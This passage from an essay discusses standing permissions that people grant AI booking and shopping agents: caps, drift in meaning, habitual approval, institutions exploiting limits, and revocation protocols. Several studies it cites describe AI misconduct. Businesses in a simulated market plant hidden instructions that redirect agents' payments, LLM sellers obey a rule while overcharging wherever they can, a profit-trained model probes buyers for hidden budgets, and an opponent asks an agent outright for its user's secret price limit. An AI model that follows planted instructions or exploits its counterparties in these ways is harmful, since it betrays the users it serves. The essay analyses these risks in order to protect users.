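Under this model, a good record cannot raise the limit the traveller has set. An agent that has handled 200 delays correctly could receive more of the authority the traveller has already agreed to, but it still could not accept 120 minutes under a 90-minute cap. Zhang and Zhang's reason is that the agent often helps produce the record used to judge it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to trading, where an agent's authority can expand, contract or recover as conditions change, but never beyond what the account holder has declared.

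Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's actions stay under the ceiling if the monitor sees every relevant action, judges its effects correctly and is beyond the agent's control. They present no measurements. They acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is difficult, because a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

Deciding which changes a permission should stay in force after is just as difficult. Providers update their agents often, and users who had to confirm every permission after every update would soon stop reading the requests. Jenkins and colleagues list as a research question what evidence should justify renewed approval after someone updates an agent or connects it to new tools. The flight permission might sensibly stay in force after routine model updates, since fixed code applies the numerical limits, but not after changes to that code, new access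 to payments or a sale of the agent's provider.

### A category with a new meaning

Suppose a traveller allows an airline to move them to "any Economy fare" at no extra cost. In March, every Economy fare includes a checked bag. In June, the airline removes the bag from its cheapest Economy fare. The permission now covers a ticket without a checked bag, although neither the traveller nor the agent has changed the permission.

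Default settings can change meaning in the same way. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required users to approve each command before it ran. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a classifier makes most of these decisions. Anthropic notified users who had never chosen a setting and switched them automatically, while users who had fixed a setting kept it.

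Anthropic's tests suggest that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than users do, so a change in what a permission means can benefit the user. Such a change can also narrow a permission, as when Claude Code's new mode ignores users' existing rules that are broad enough to let almost any command run.

An OAuth scope with an open-ended definition can come to cover more than the user agreed to. If a shop adds a new operation to what it counts as managing an order, a token from a customer who agreed years ago may cover that operation too. The shop should leave new operations out of existing grants until the customer approves them.

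When a traveller agrees to "any Economy fare", the agent can record that this means a checked bag, a standard seat and the current refund terms, then compare later offers with that list. Comparing names or published descriptions is not enough, because the service behind them can change while they stay the same, as Zhang and Zhang point out for software tools.

### Fading attention

Even when nothing else changes, users can forget that a permission exists. The best evidence comes from subscriptions that renew until the customer cancels.

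Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied ten subscription services in *Selling Subscriptions*, using records from a large US payment card network. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but when a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give the service new card details to keep it. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully after the replacement, which suggests that people had not simply switched to another card.

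Einav and colleagues used two models to estimate how much more the services earn because of this inertia. The first assumes that customers forget about their subscriptions. Under that assumption, customers made an active choice in only about 18% of months on average, and the services earned 87% more than they would have from fully attentive customers. The gain ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another. The second model assumes that customers pay attention but find canceling a nuisance, and its average gain is 120%. The data fit both explanations, although the researchers suspect that forgetting matters more.

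Both models take the original subscribers as given, so they leave out people who never sign up because they expect to forget to cancel. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, found many such people. Their 2018 experiment randomly varied the trial subscription that a European newspaper offered to about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically.

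During the trial period, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription when the offer renewed automatically than when it did not. Over the whole study, which continued for 20 months after the trial, 23% fewer ever subscribed. Readers offered automatic renewal were subscribed on more days than the others in the first months after the trial, but on fewer days later. The extra subscribers in those first months hardly used the newspaper's website.

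Miller and colleagues estimate that roughly half of one newspaper's readers are prone to inertia. Each month, such a reader has an 81% to 85% chance of not cancelling a subscription they no longer want. At that rate, between 28% and 38% would still be paying after six months. But Miller and colleagues also estimate that more than four-fifths of these readers know they are likely to delay. Cancelling at this newspaper meant telephoning, writing or using a contact form, so an easier process might produce less inertia.

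Standing permissions may be even easier to forget than subscriptions, because many never produce a charge on a bank statement. But users who expect to forget may refuse permissions with no end date. More travellers might therefore grant an airline a permission if it expired automatically.

### Approving by habit

People can also keep answering questions after they stop paying attention to them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request in each session.

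Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its new default. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because we would expect it if people got used to clicking "approve".

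Some users avoid the questions altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Users examined larger questions more carefully, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A booking agent could therefore combine related questions. If an airline's change also affects a hotel night and an airport transfer, the agent could present one revised itinerary instead of three separate requests.

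### Trust or neglect

Users may have good reason to check an agent's work less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

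Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An employer would likewise stop checking every ticket after seeing a new assistant book fifty trips correctly.

This is a reasonable defence of growing trust, but the data don't show that the trust is well placed. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers see most results quickly, whereas a traveller may not discover a bad change until the day of the flight.

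Providers could compare each user's approvals before and after an agent's errors to tell whether the user trusts the agent for good reason or has stopped paying attention. A user whose trust is justified should check more after a mistake, and should worry less about changes that cause a five-minute delay than about changes that lose a refund. An inattentive user would approve everything at the same rate, whatever the agent's record.

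Providers could also compare the changes users undo with those an independent reviewer judges to be wrong. If users reverse two changes in a hundred, they are probably paying attention if the reviewer also finds two wrong, but probably not if the reviewer finds twenty. With users' agreement, a provider could repeat Anthropic's planted-command test over several months, using false booking changes that never take effect. This would show whether attention declines over the life of a permission as well as within one session.

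### Expiry, renewal and summaries

An expiry date limits how long any kind of drift can continue, even if nobody notices it. It suits flights and hotel stays because the permission can end shortly before the trip and doesn't need renewal. But it doesn't limit how much can change before then, so the permission still needs a cap on the total change.

Subscriptions, utility contracts and leases have no natural end, so permissions to change them need periodic renewal. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose every six months whether to continue would cut the extra revenue from inertia by 45% in the forgetting model and 48% in the nuisance model. Asking every six months, rather than monthly, would therefore achieve much of the benefit. But the forgetting model assumes that customers pay full attention whenever they have to choose.

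Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. A person with twelve open-ended permissions would get 24 renewal requests a year, and if each took only one click, many people would soon approve them by habit. The renewals would then do harm, because an institution could cite a recent approval as evidence of fresh consent.

Card replacement probably works better than a one-click reminder because continuing takes some effort and doing nothing ends the subscription. Renewing a standing permission could work the same way. The agent might write: "Your phone bill has risen from $40 to $45 since January. What is the most the company may charge without asking you?" The user would have to enter a number, and the permission would lapse if they didn't answer.

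Letting a permission lapse is less disruptive than letting a subscription lapse. If a permission to change a phone contract lapses, the user keeps the contract and the agent goes back to asking about changes. But if renewal is too much trouble, people may let useful permissions lapse and then approve the agent's requests without reading them. Fewer, better-timed renewals are likely to help more than frequent ones.

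Agents can reduce the number of permissions a user has to review by letting unused ones expire without asking the user. They should ask mainly about permissions that an institution has used since the last review, because those are the most likely to have come to cover more than the user meant. Using a bank mandate or OAuth refresh token, by contrast, often delays its expiry instead of prompting a review.

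Summaries need no answer, so they don't train people to click "approve", but they help only people who read them. A list of twelve separate $5 rises could look harmless. A useful summary compares the current arrangement with the original, such as "This bill was $40 when you gave permission and is now $100." The agent could send it when the total change reaches half the cap rather than on a fixed date, so that a message would usually mean something had changed.

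## How institutions can exploit a permission that stays within its limits

A traveller who allows delays of up to 60 minutes may expect most to last 10 or 20 minutes, but the airline has not promised that. If a longer delay saves the airline more money and has no downside for it, the airline can propose the full 60 minutes every time. The agent will accept because the change meets every condition the traveller set.

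### What a free permission is worth

Suppose each 15 minutes of delay gains the airline £4, perhaps because it can resell a seat on the earlier flight, while the traveller loses time worth £10. If the permission lets the airline move the traveller by up to 60 minutes without paying, the airline uses the full hour. It gains £16 and the traveller loses £40, so together they are £24 worse off.

If the airline had to pay the traveller £10 for each 15 minutes it moved their flight, a gain of £4 per 15 minutes would not cover the payment, and the traveller would keep the original flight. On a day when an aircraft breaks down, the gain might be £14 per 15 minutes. The airline would then move the traveller by an hour and gain £16 after paying them £40, while the traveller would lose nothing overall.

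| Airline's gain per 15 minutes | Payment per 15 minutes | Delay | Airline's result | Traveller's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | None | 60 minutes | +£16 | −£40 |
| £4 | £10 | None | £0 | £0 |
| £14 | None | 60 minutes | +£56 | −£40 |
| £14 | £10 | 60 minutes | +£16 | £0 |

An airline that gains g and pays p per 15 minutes of delay keeps (g − p) × m/15 from a delay of m minutes. If g is larger than p, the airline earns most by delaying the traveller as long as the permission allows. If p is larger, it does best by not moving the traveller. The payment works well only if it is close to the traveller's real loss. Suppose that loss is £10 per 15 minutes. With a payment of £5, an airline that gains £6 would impose the delay even though the traveller loses more than the airline gains. With a payment of £20, an airline that gains £14 would not move the traveller even though its gain would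 exceed the traveller's loss.

An institution doesn't always gain more from a longer delay. An airline that is waiting 25 minutes for a late crew gains nothing by waiting longer. A timetable change also affects everyone on board, so the airline can't tailor it to the limit in one traveller's permission. An institution can exploit a permission more easily when it chooses an outcome for each customer separately, as when it rebooks people from a cancelled flight, assigns hotel rooms or replaces missing groceries.

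### Worse treatment for people who will accept it

An institution can also learn from a permission what changes the person will accept. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and has seats on two others, which land 20 and 80 minutes later than the original. It could put a traveller who allows a 30-minute delay on the first and a traveller who allows a 90-minute delay on the second, which would keep both changes within the limits and leave a spare seat on the first to sell at a high last-minute fare.

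Nobody has yet documented institutions exploiting standing permissions in this way, but UK insurers did something similar with automatic renewals for years. When a policy renews automatically, the insurer sets next year's price and the customer accepts it by doing nothing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that most home and motor insurers identified the customers least likely to switch and considered this when setting prices. Some customers' prices then rose at each renewal, which is known as price walking. Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reports the regulator's interim estimate that about six million people could save £1.2 billion a year if they paid the average premium for their risk.

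Automatic renewal was a key factor in high prices for home insurance but not for motor insurance, according to Mondaq (2019). Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study* reports that a third of the customers who paid high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. These associations don't prove that automatic renewal caused the higher prices, because people who choose it may also be less inclined to shop around.

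Since January 2022, insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the results for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. In home insurance, existing customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the rule and £49.17 more after it. In motor insurance, existing customers are lower risks and should pay less. They paid £20.76 less than new customers before the rule and £109.19 less after it.

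Part of the change came from higher prices for new customers. In a period of high inflation, the average motor insurance price rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for existing ones. After allowing for other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that the rules lowered motor insurance prices by £6.63 per policy. Their central estimate of the benefit is £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

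The ban therefore shifted costs between customers more than it lowered prices overall. A similar rule for bookings would probably help travellers who grant wide permissions, but those who grant narrow ones might lose some of the good treatment they now get because the others are treated worse.

### How an institution learns the limits

The airline can push a change right up to a permission's limit only if it knows or can guess that limit. In AP2, the shop sees the limits on items, and the payment companies see the limits on amounts. A shop selling trainers therefore doesn't need to know that the user would pay up to $200. If it knew, it could charge $200 for a pair it usually sells for $170.

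The agent must also reveal only the parts of a mandate that a company needs for its test. If the user would accept red or blue shoes and the cart contains the red pair, the agent can hide the blue option. The trusted surface may add decoy entries so the shop can't count the hidden alternatives.

But the separation works only while different companies do the checking. AP2 allows one company to play several roles. Its example is a shop that also supplies the payment credential, which would let the shop see both the items and the maximum price. Companies could also share mandates under private agreements, which the protocol leaves outside its scope. An airline that checked a change mandate would also see the 60-minute limit.

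An airline that can't see a permission's limit can search for it by proposing progressively shorter delays, such as 120, 105, 90, 75 and 60 minutes. The first one the agent accepts without asking the traveller is the longest of these that the permission allows. Starting high helps the airline because if it started with a 15-minute delay and the agent accepted, that would use up one of the permitted changes. A rule that declines proposals the traveller has already refused twice wouldn't prevent this, since each proposal is different.

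The airline can also guess from the speed of a reply whether the agent decided or asked a person. A reply within two seconds probably came from the agent alone, while three hours suggests that it asked someone. The airline may not need to test each customer, because if a popular agent suggests a 90-minute cap to everyone, most of its users will probably have that cap.

*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) studies how an agent's offers can reveal private information. In its example, Alice's agent has a private budget of $3,000 for health insurance and offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The insurer could estimate the budget from the shrinking increases, even though cryptography prevents it from reading the figure. Adding controlled randomness to the agent's offers made an opponent's guesses 43–50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

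Some opponents ask the agent outright for its user's secret limit. In a test item from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take, and the agent must not reveal it.

Probing can also emerge without anyone planning it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a seller that negotiates with several buyers in separate private chats. Each buyer has a hidden budget, and the seller has too few messages to bargain at length with everyone. General-purpose models tended to fix on the highest early bid. A model rewarded for profit during training learned to anchor buyers to high prices and probe for larger budgets, and it earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models. An airline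 that trained its rebooking system to reduce costs might unintentionally produce similar behaviour.

### Tied prices and bundled offers

The institution can also pressure the user into granting the permission in the first place. Suppose an airline raises the price of a £100 ticket to £130, then offers £30 off to anyone who grants a 90-minute permission. Travellers who refuse now pay £30 more for the same ticket, though the airline can describe the discount as a reward for flexibility. An agent could expose this by comparing the fare with earlier prices and with other airlines' fares. A regulator could also check how many people buy the ticket without granting the permission. If almost nobody does, the airline may have set that price to deter them.

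Institutions can also combine a welcome change with a bad one. An airline might offer a free checked bag together with a 55-minute delay and ask for a single yes or no. Every field passes the agent's test, although a traveller with only a backpack gains nothing from the bag. If the delay were 75 minutes, the agent would refer the offer to the traveller, who might agree because of the bag. The agent should ask the airline to offer the two parts separately. If the airline refuses, the agent should put the delay first when it asks the traveller.

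The wording of a refusal can have a similar effect. To decline Amazon Prime, customers had to press a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which presented refusing a paid subscription as losing a benefit. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. In September 2025, days after the trial opened, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers.

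The settlement bans that button and requires a clear way to decline. It lasts ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. Amazon admitted no guilt (Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025)), and its spokesman said the company had always followed the law. Because the FTC alleged illegal conduct, the case is weak evidence about institutions that keep to a permission's limits. It is better evidence of how much, and for how long, a company can earn from the way it asks for consent. Some of the automatic refunds, of up to $51 each, go to people who signed up as early as June 2019, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

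### Experiments with buying and selling agents

The insurance and Amazon cases involved human customers, but researchers have also built markets in which software represents both sides. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market where sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more about a faulty car than its owner does. Four sellers competed for four buyers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each buyer had an equal chance of a big or a small problem. The cheap treatment solved only small problems, and the expensive one solved both.

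In an experiment, sellers with no rules and no stated goal planned to give every buyer the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. When a liability rule forced them to solve each buyer's problem, they did, but still overcharged whenever they could. This is the closest experimental parallel to a standing permission, because the sellers obeyed the rule and exploited what it didn't cover.

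Buyers did little to stop sellers from cheating. They judged sellers by the level of their prices and didn't work out which treatment was most profitable for the seller at those prices. In one version with 16 rounds, sellers were told to maximise their own income, and buyers could recognise a seller who had cheated them. The four buyers together earned an average of $55, when they could have had $102 by staying out of the market. Sellers told to maximise both sides' total income rarely cheated, but an airline has little reason to give its agent that instruction.

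*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which agents ordered food or hired contractors for their users. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and the agent had to find the cheapest business that offered all of them. The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves.

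Agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Consumer welfare fell when agents received 100 search results instead of three.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses add misleading text to their descriptions, such as fake awards, false warnings about rivals and hidden instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

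The preference for the first proposal is still relevant because a standing permission builds in the same flaw. The agent accepts any change within the limits without checking whether the airline had something better. It would accept a 55-minute delay even if a flight landing ten minutes after the original one had a free seat. The agent should therefore look at the other available flights, or ask the airline for them, before accepting a change.

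Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later test, also found that leading models arranging meetings and negotiating purchases usually completed the task but often accepted a poor time or price. Telling them to act in the user's best interest improved their results but did not solve the problem.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling real goods that belonged to 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a $100 budget and couldn't intervene. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

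Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, but an airline can afford a better model than most travellers and has more reason to use it aggressively. Fixed code would stop the airline's model from exceeding a 60-minute limit on delays, but it wouldn't help the traveller get 10 minutes instead of 55, and the traveller might never know that 10 was possible.

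### The institutions' case

An institution that uses a permission fully may be doing nothing wrong, because flexibility has value. If one passenger has to take a later flight, it is better to move someone who doesn't mind. Suppose a traveller loses only £2 for each 15 minutes of delay, so an hour's delay costs them £8. If the airline gains £16 from that delay, any payment between £8 and £16 leaves both better off. Quick acceptance can also help other passengers, because the airline can release seats sooner after a cancellation.

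Competition may pass some of the saving on to customers even if institutions don't pay them for individual changes. An airline that spends less on operations can sell cheaper tickets, and if its rivals do the same, fares fall. Evidence from the insurance market partly supports this. Oxera reports that insurers were profitable but that the FCA found no evidence of excessive profits, so insurers may have spent much of what loyal customers overpaid on competing for new ones.

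But the saving went largely to people who shopped around, and those who renewed without comparing prices paid for it. An airline could likewise use savings from wide permissions to lower only the fares that appear first in search results. A traveller who gives up flexibility should therefore get either a lower fare at booking or a payment when the airline uses the permission.

### Paying for changes and hiding limits

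A developer could add a compensation field to the permission, such as £10 for each 15 minutes of delay. The agent would then accept a 45-minute delay only if the airline's proposal included £30. This would give the airline a reason to keep delays short, and nobody would need to investigate its motives. Travellers could also set their own rate, much as passengers do when an airline asks for volunteers to leave an overbooked flight. The airline would first move the travellers who mind least, because they would ask for the least money.

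Compensation has two main weaknesses. An airline that already has a contractual right to move the flight may use that right and pay nothing. And if it pays in vouchers that expire, £30 may be worth much less to the traveller and will deter the airline less. The field should specify money, or set how much a voucher counts for.

Hiding the limits needs less cooperation. The agent keeps them private, checks each proposal against them and tells the airline only whether it accepts. To make probing harder, the agent could refer all further changes on a booking to the traveller after two proposals outside the limits. It could also choose a random limit for each booking, somewhat below the one the traveller set, but it would then ask the traveller about a few changes they would have accepted.

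Secrecy makes disputes harder, because the airline could suspect the traveller of inventing a stricter limit afterwards. To address this, the agent could give the airline a hash of the limits at the time of booking, combined with random data so that the airline can't guess the contents. In a dispute, the agent would reveal the limits and the random data, and the airline could check that they matched the hash. But secrecy can't stop the airline from guessing that most people allow an hour, and it doesn't protect travellers who had to disclose their limits to get a ticket.

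### Equal treatment and audits

An equal-treatment rule would forbid the airline from choosing a worse change because a traveller's limit allows it. The insurance ban was similar, but it had a clear reference point because an insurer can calculate what it would charge a new customer with the same risk. Booking changes have no such reference point. If only one seat is left on the flight that lands 20 minutes later, the airline has to treat two travellers differently, and it is sensible to give the seat to the one with the stricter limit.

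A workable rule would forbid the airline from withholding a better available option, and would require it to pay a traveller whom it moves further than another because that traveller set wider limits. This would protect people who grant wide permissions and preserve their reason to grant them.

A single traveller can't tell from one 58-minute delay whether the airline follows such a rule. An agent provider with thousands of customers on the same airline could compare people from the same cancelled flight, some with a 30-minute limit and others with a 90-minute one. If the first group mostly receives proposals with delays of 25 to 30 minutes and the second group 85 to 90, while earlier seats remain empty, the airline is probably basing its proposals on the limits.

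The audit has to include proposals that agents or travellers refused. If agents automatically accept only delays of up to 30 minutes, the accepted delays will be shorter on average whether or not the airline behaves fairly. Auditors also need the airline's data on empty seats. A regulator could require airlines to supply it, as the FCA requires home and motor insurers to report pricing data and attest that they comply with the pricing rules.

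Patterns justify an investigation, but they aren't proof. When FCA supervisors looked into insurers whose prices seemed to rise with loyalty, they generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation, according to Chan and colleagues. Such rules also cost money. Smaller insurers that answered a voluntary survey reported average one-off costs of £5.0 million for the whole package of rules, while the FCA had predicted £2.2 million. However, firms with high costs may have been more likely to reply.

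Agent providers can hide limits, ask for alternatives and compare proposals across their own customers now, without waiting for regulators, as long as those customers agree to the use of their data. Compensation requires the airline's consent or a law, so it will probably come later, perhaps first from airlines that want to persuade cautious travellers to grant a permission.

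## Withdrawing a permission and making good a wrongful change

A user who suspects an institution of exploiting a permission can withdraw it. But the withdrawal takes effect only once it reaches every system that can act on the permission, and an unwanted change can go through before then.

### A hotel swap already in the queue

Suppose a guest has booked a double room on a hotel's fourth floor and lets the hotel move them to any other double at the same price. At 14:00 the hotel proposes a room on the second floor. The guest's agent finds that the permission allows the swap and sends its acceptance to a booking service that connects agents with hotels. The service queues the acceptance for delivery at 16:00.

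At 15:00 the guest learns that builders are working on the second floor and presses "revoke". The agent stops, its provider cancels the agent's token, and the app shows "Permission withdrawn". At 16:00 the booking service delivers the acceptance using its own credentials, and the hotel moves the guest.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a similar case, in which a message already in a queue lets a remote worker complete a reservation after the original program has stopped. They note that cancelling a task under MCP or A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, is only a request. A successful reply means that the other system received the request or tried to comply, and some of the work may continue. They also cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent software in which some work continued after a cancellation or timeout.

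The provider could stop everything the agent had started, but that might include work someone else had authorised, such as a room change for the guest's travelling companion.

### Ending the authority everywhere

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives each permission a version number. To withdraw version 1 of the guest's permission, the systems involved would take three steps:

1. End the authority at its source. A central record retires version 1, so nobody can use it to issue new credentials or pass authority to another agent. The record also fixes a list of the systems involved and the messages already sent under version 1.
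2. Block late actions at each provider. The hotel's booking system starts rejecting any action that relies on version 1. If it accepted one before the block, it issues a receipt showing that the action came first.
3. Account for messages in transit. Every message has its own identifier, and the receiving system must report that it accepted the message, rejected it or let it expire. Otherwise the booking service could report an empty queue just after sending the acceptance, while the hotel reported an empty inbox just before receiving it.

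If the hotel set its block at 15:20, it would reject the acceptance that arrived at 16:00. But an acceptance that arrived at 15:10 would still go through, even though the guest had withdrawn permission at 15:00. The protocol would record that swap but not reverse it.

The protocol reports that the old authority can no longer cause a new action, that something is still live, or that the evidence is incomplete. It never treats a timeout as success. An app could copy this by showing "Withdrawn", "One acceptance is still on its way" or "The hotel has not confirmed".

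The protocol also handles shared bookings. If two partners have each given the agent a permission that is sufficient alone and one withdraws, the agent can continue under the other's permission, but only after the system checks that this permission is current and records the switch. The switch can't change or widen the remaining action. If the booking needs both partners' permission, either partner can end the agent's permission to act by withdrawing.

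### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In seven of them, a program tried to complete an action under authority that someone had since cancelled or ended.

| What happened before the late action | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Authority ended at its source, with no block at the provider | 1 | Accepted |
| Authority ended and provider blocked | 2 | Rejected both times |
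| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with an older process still running | 1 | Rejected |

In the first three rows, the program had scheduled the action before anyone intervened. The comparison therefore supports Zhu and Wang's conclusion that the block at the provider explained the different outcomes. The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and shared authority. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to break the protocol's rules.

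These small tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they ran entirely on local software. The "actions" were harmless records, and no network, hotel or bank was involved. The tests didn't measure how often late actions happen in practice or how quickly a real hotel could set a block. Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol is safe under certain assumptions, including that every route to a protected action passes through a block. That assumption would fail if a receptionist could enter a swap by hand.

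If a hotel offers no reliable way to block an action or check its status, the protocol can only report that the evidence is incomplete. That would probably be the usual result at first, because hotels would have to change their booking systems to take part.

### OAuth, AP2 and US stop-payment rules

Existing systems handle withdrawal less completely. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; ed. Lodderstedt), published as RFC 7009, sets out the standard way for an app to notify an OAuth server that the app no longer needs a token. The server may also cancel related tokens. Cancellation takes effect immediately in principle, but some servers may receive notice of it later than others.

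If the server can cancel access tokens, cancelling a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. If it can't, an app may keep its access until its current token expires, often up to an hour later. Cancelling the guest's token wouldn't stop the hotel swap even if it worked perfectly, because the booking service uses its own credentials.

AP2 only recommends keeping mandates short-lived, and this helps little with a hotel permission that lasts for months. A signed mandate is also difficult to take back, because a company with a copy can verify the signature without contacting the user. A mandate for changes should therefore require the hotel to check, just before it applies a swap, that the guest hasn't withdrawn permission.

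*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticises an older version of AP2 (0.1) because removing an agent from a list of approved agents required a manual update at every payment processor. BIAN offers its own protocol as the remedy.

US banking rules instead set a deadline for stopping a recurring payment. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, the consumer must tell the bank at least three business days before the payment is due. If the bank asks for written confirmation of a telephone order, the order lapses after 14 days unless the consumer sends it. An agent that phones the bank but doesn't send the confirmation could therefore let the payments start again.

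Stopping one payment differs from withdrawing the whole authorisation. The CFPB explains that once a bank knows an authorisation is no longer valid, it must block all future payments under that authorisation without waiting for the company to stop collecting. This resembles the block in Zhu and Wang's protocol, because the bank can refuse payment whatever the company does.

A hotel could publish a similar deadline, perhaps promising to act on a withdrawal within 15 minutes. It could also give guests the right to undo, free of charge, any swap accepted during that time. Guests would then know what "withdrawn" meant, even without a more elaborate protocol.

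### Whether the institution knew

The law also distinguishes between ending an agent's authority and telling the third party that it has ended. The main US reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. It bases actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal (here the guest) wants, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes because of something the principal has communicated.

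Ending an agent's actual authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If the hotel had dealt with the guest's agent for weeks and heard nothing about the withdrawal, it could argue that the 16:00 acceptance was valid. If the guest had emailed the hotel at 15:00, that argument would be much weaker.

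The guest should therefore send the withdrawal to the hotel as well as the agent, and ask for an acknowledgement. If the permission involves payments, the guest should also tell the bank. A provider could let the guest do all this with one button, as long as the app showed which recipients had confirmed.

When a withdrawal takes effect also depends on the company's terms. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) let customers revoke an agent's access at any time in their account settings, after which the agent may no longer act for them. The terms don't cover what happens to an order the agent has just placed. Under the agreement for Target's debit card, a customer's authorisation continues until notice of withdrawal arrives in time for Target and the customer's bank to act on it.

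### Withdrawing the permission or ending the contract

Withdrawing a standing permission or letting it lapse doesn't normally end the underlying contract, so a hotel guest still has to pay for the room. The hotel also keeps any right its own terms give it to change rooms. Room changes it validly made before the withdrawal stand unless the guest has a right to undo them.

If a hotel took £30 off the price in return for permission to change a booking, it might fairly ask for some of that back when the guest withdraws the permission early. A £100 fee, however, would punish the guest for withdrawing. The agent should show any such charge when the guest grants the permission, since it affects whether the guest can really change their mind.

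Some guests will want to leave the contract too, but the laws that make cancelling easier mostly concern subscriptions and online purchases:

- In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. It still applies although a court struck down the FTC's more detailed rule in 2025. California also requires companies to let customers who subscribed online cancel online.
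- The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 includes reminders, cooling-off periods and a straightforward way to leave a subscription. The government has postponed the start of these rules, so an agent should check whether they cover a particular contract.
- Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required businesses that sell to consumers online to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function wherever the consumer has a legal right to withdraw. That right usually lasts 14 days. Some countries go further, including Germany, which has required an online cancellation button for many continuing contracts since 2022.

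None of these helps the hotel guest much. The EU right to withdraw doesn't cover a hotel stay on fixed dates, and the UK's ordinary 14-day right has a similar exception. The guest therefore depends mainly on the booking's cancellation terms.

Apps should keep withdrawing a permission separate from cancelling a booking. A guest who tells an agent to "stop letting the hotel change things" hasn't asked it to cancel the holiday. If the agent finds the hotel's cancellation button first and presses it, the guest could lose the room and the deposit.

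### An acceptance the guest never authorised

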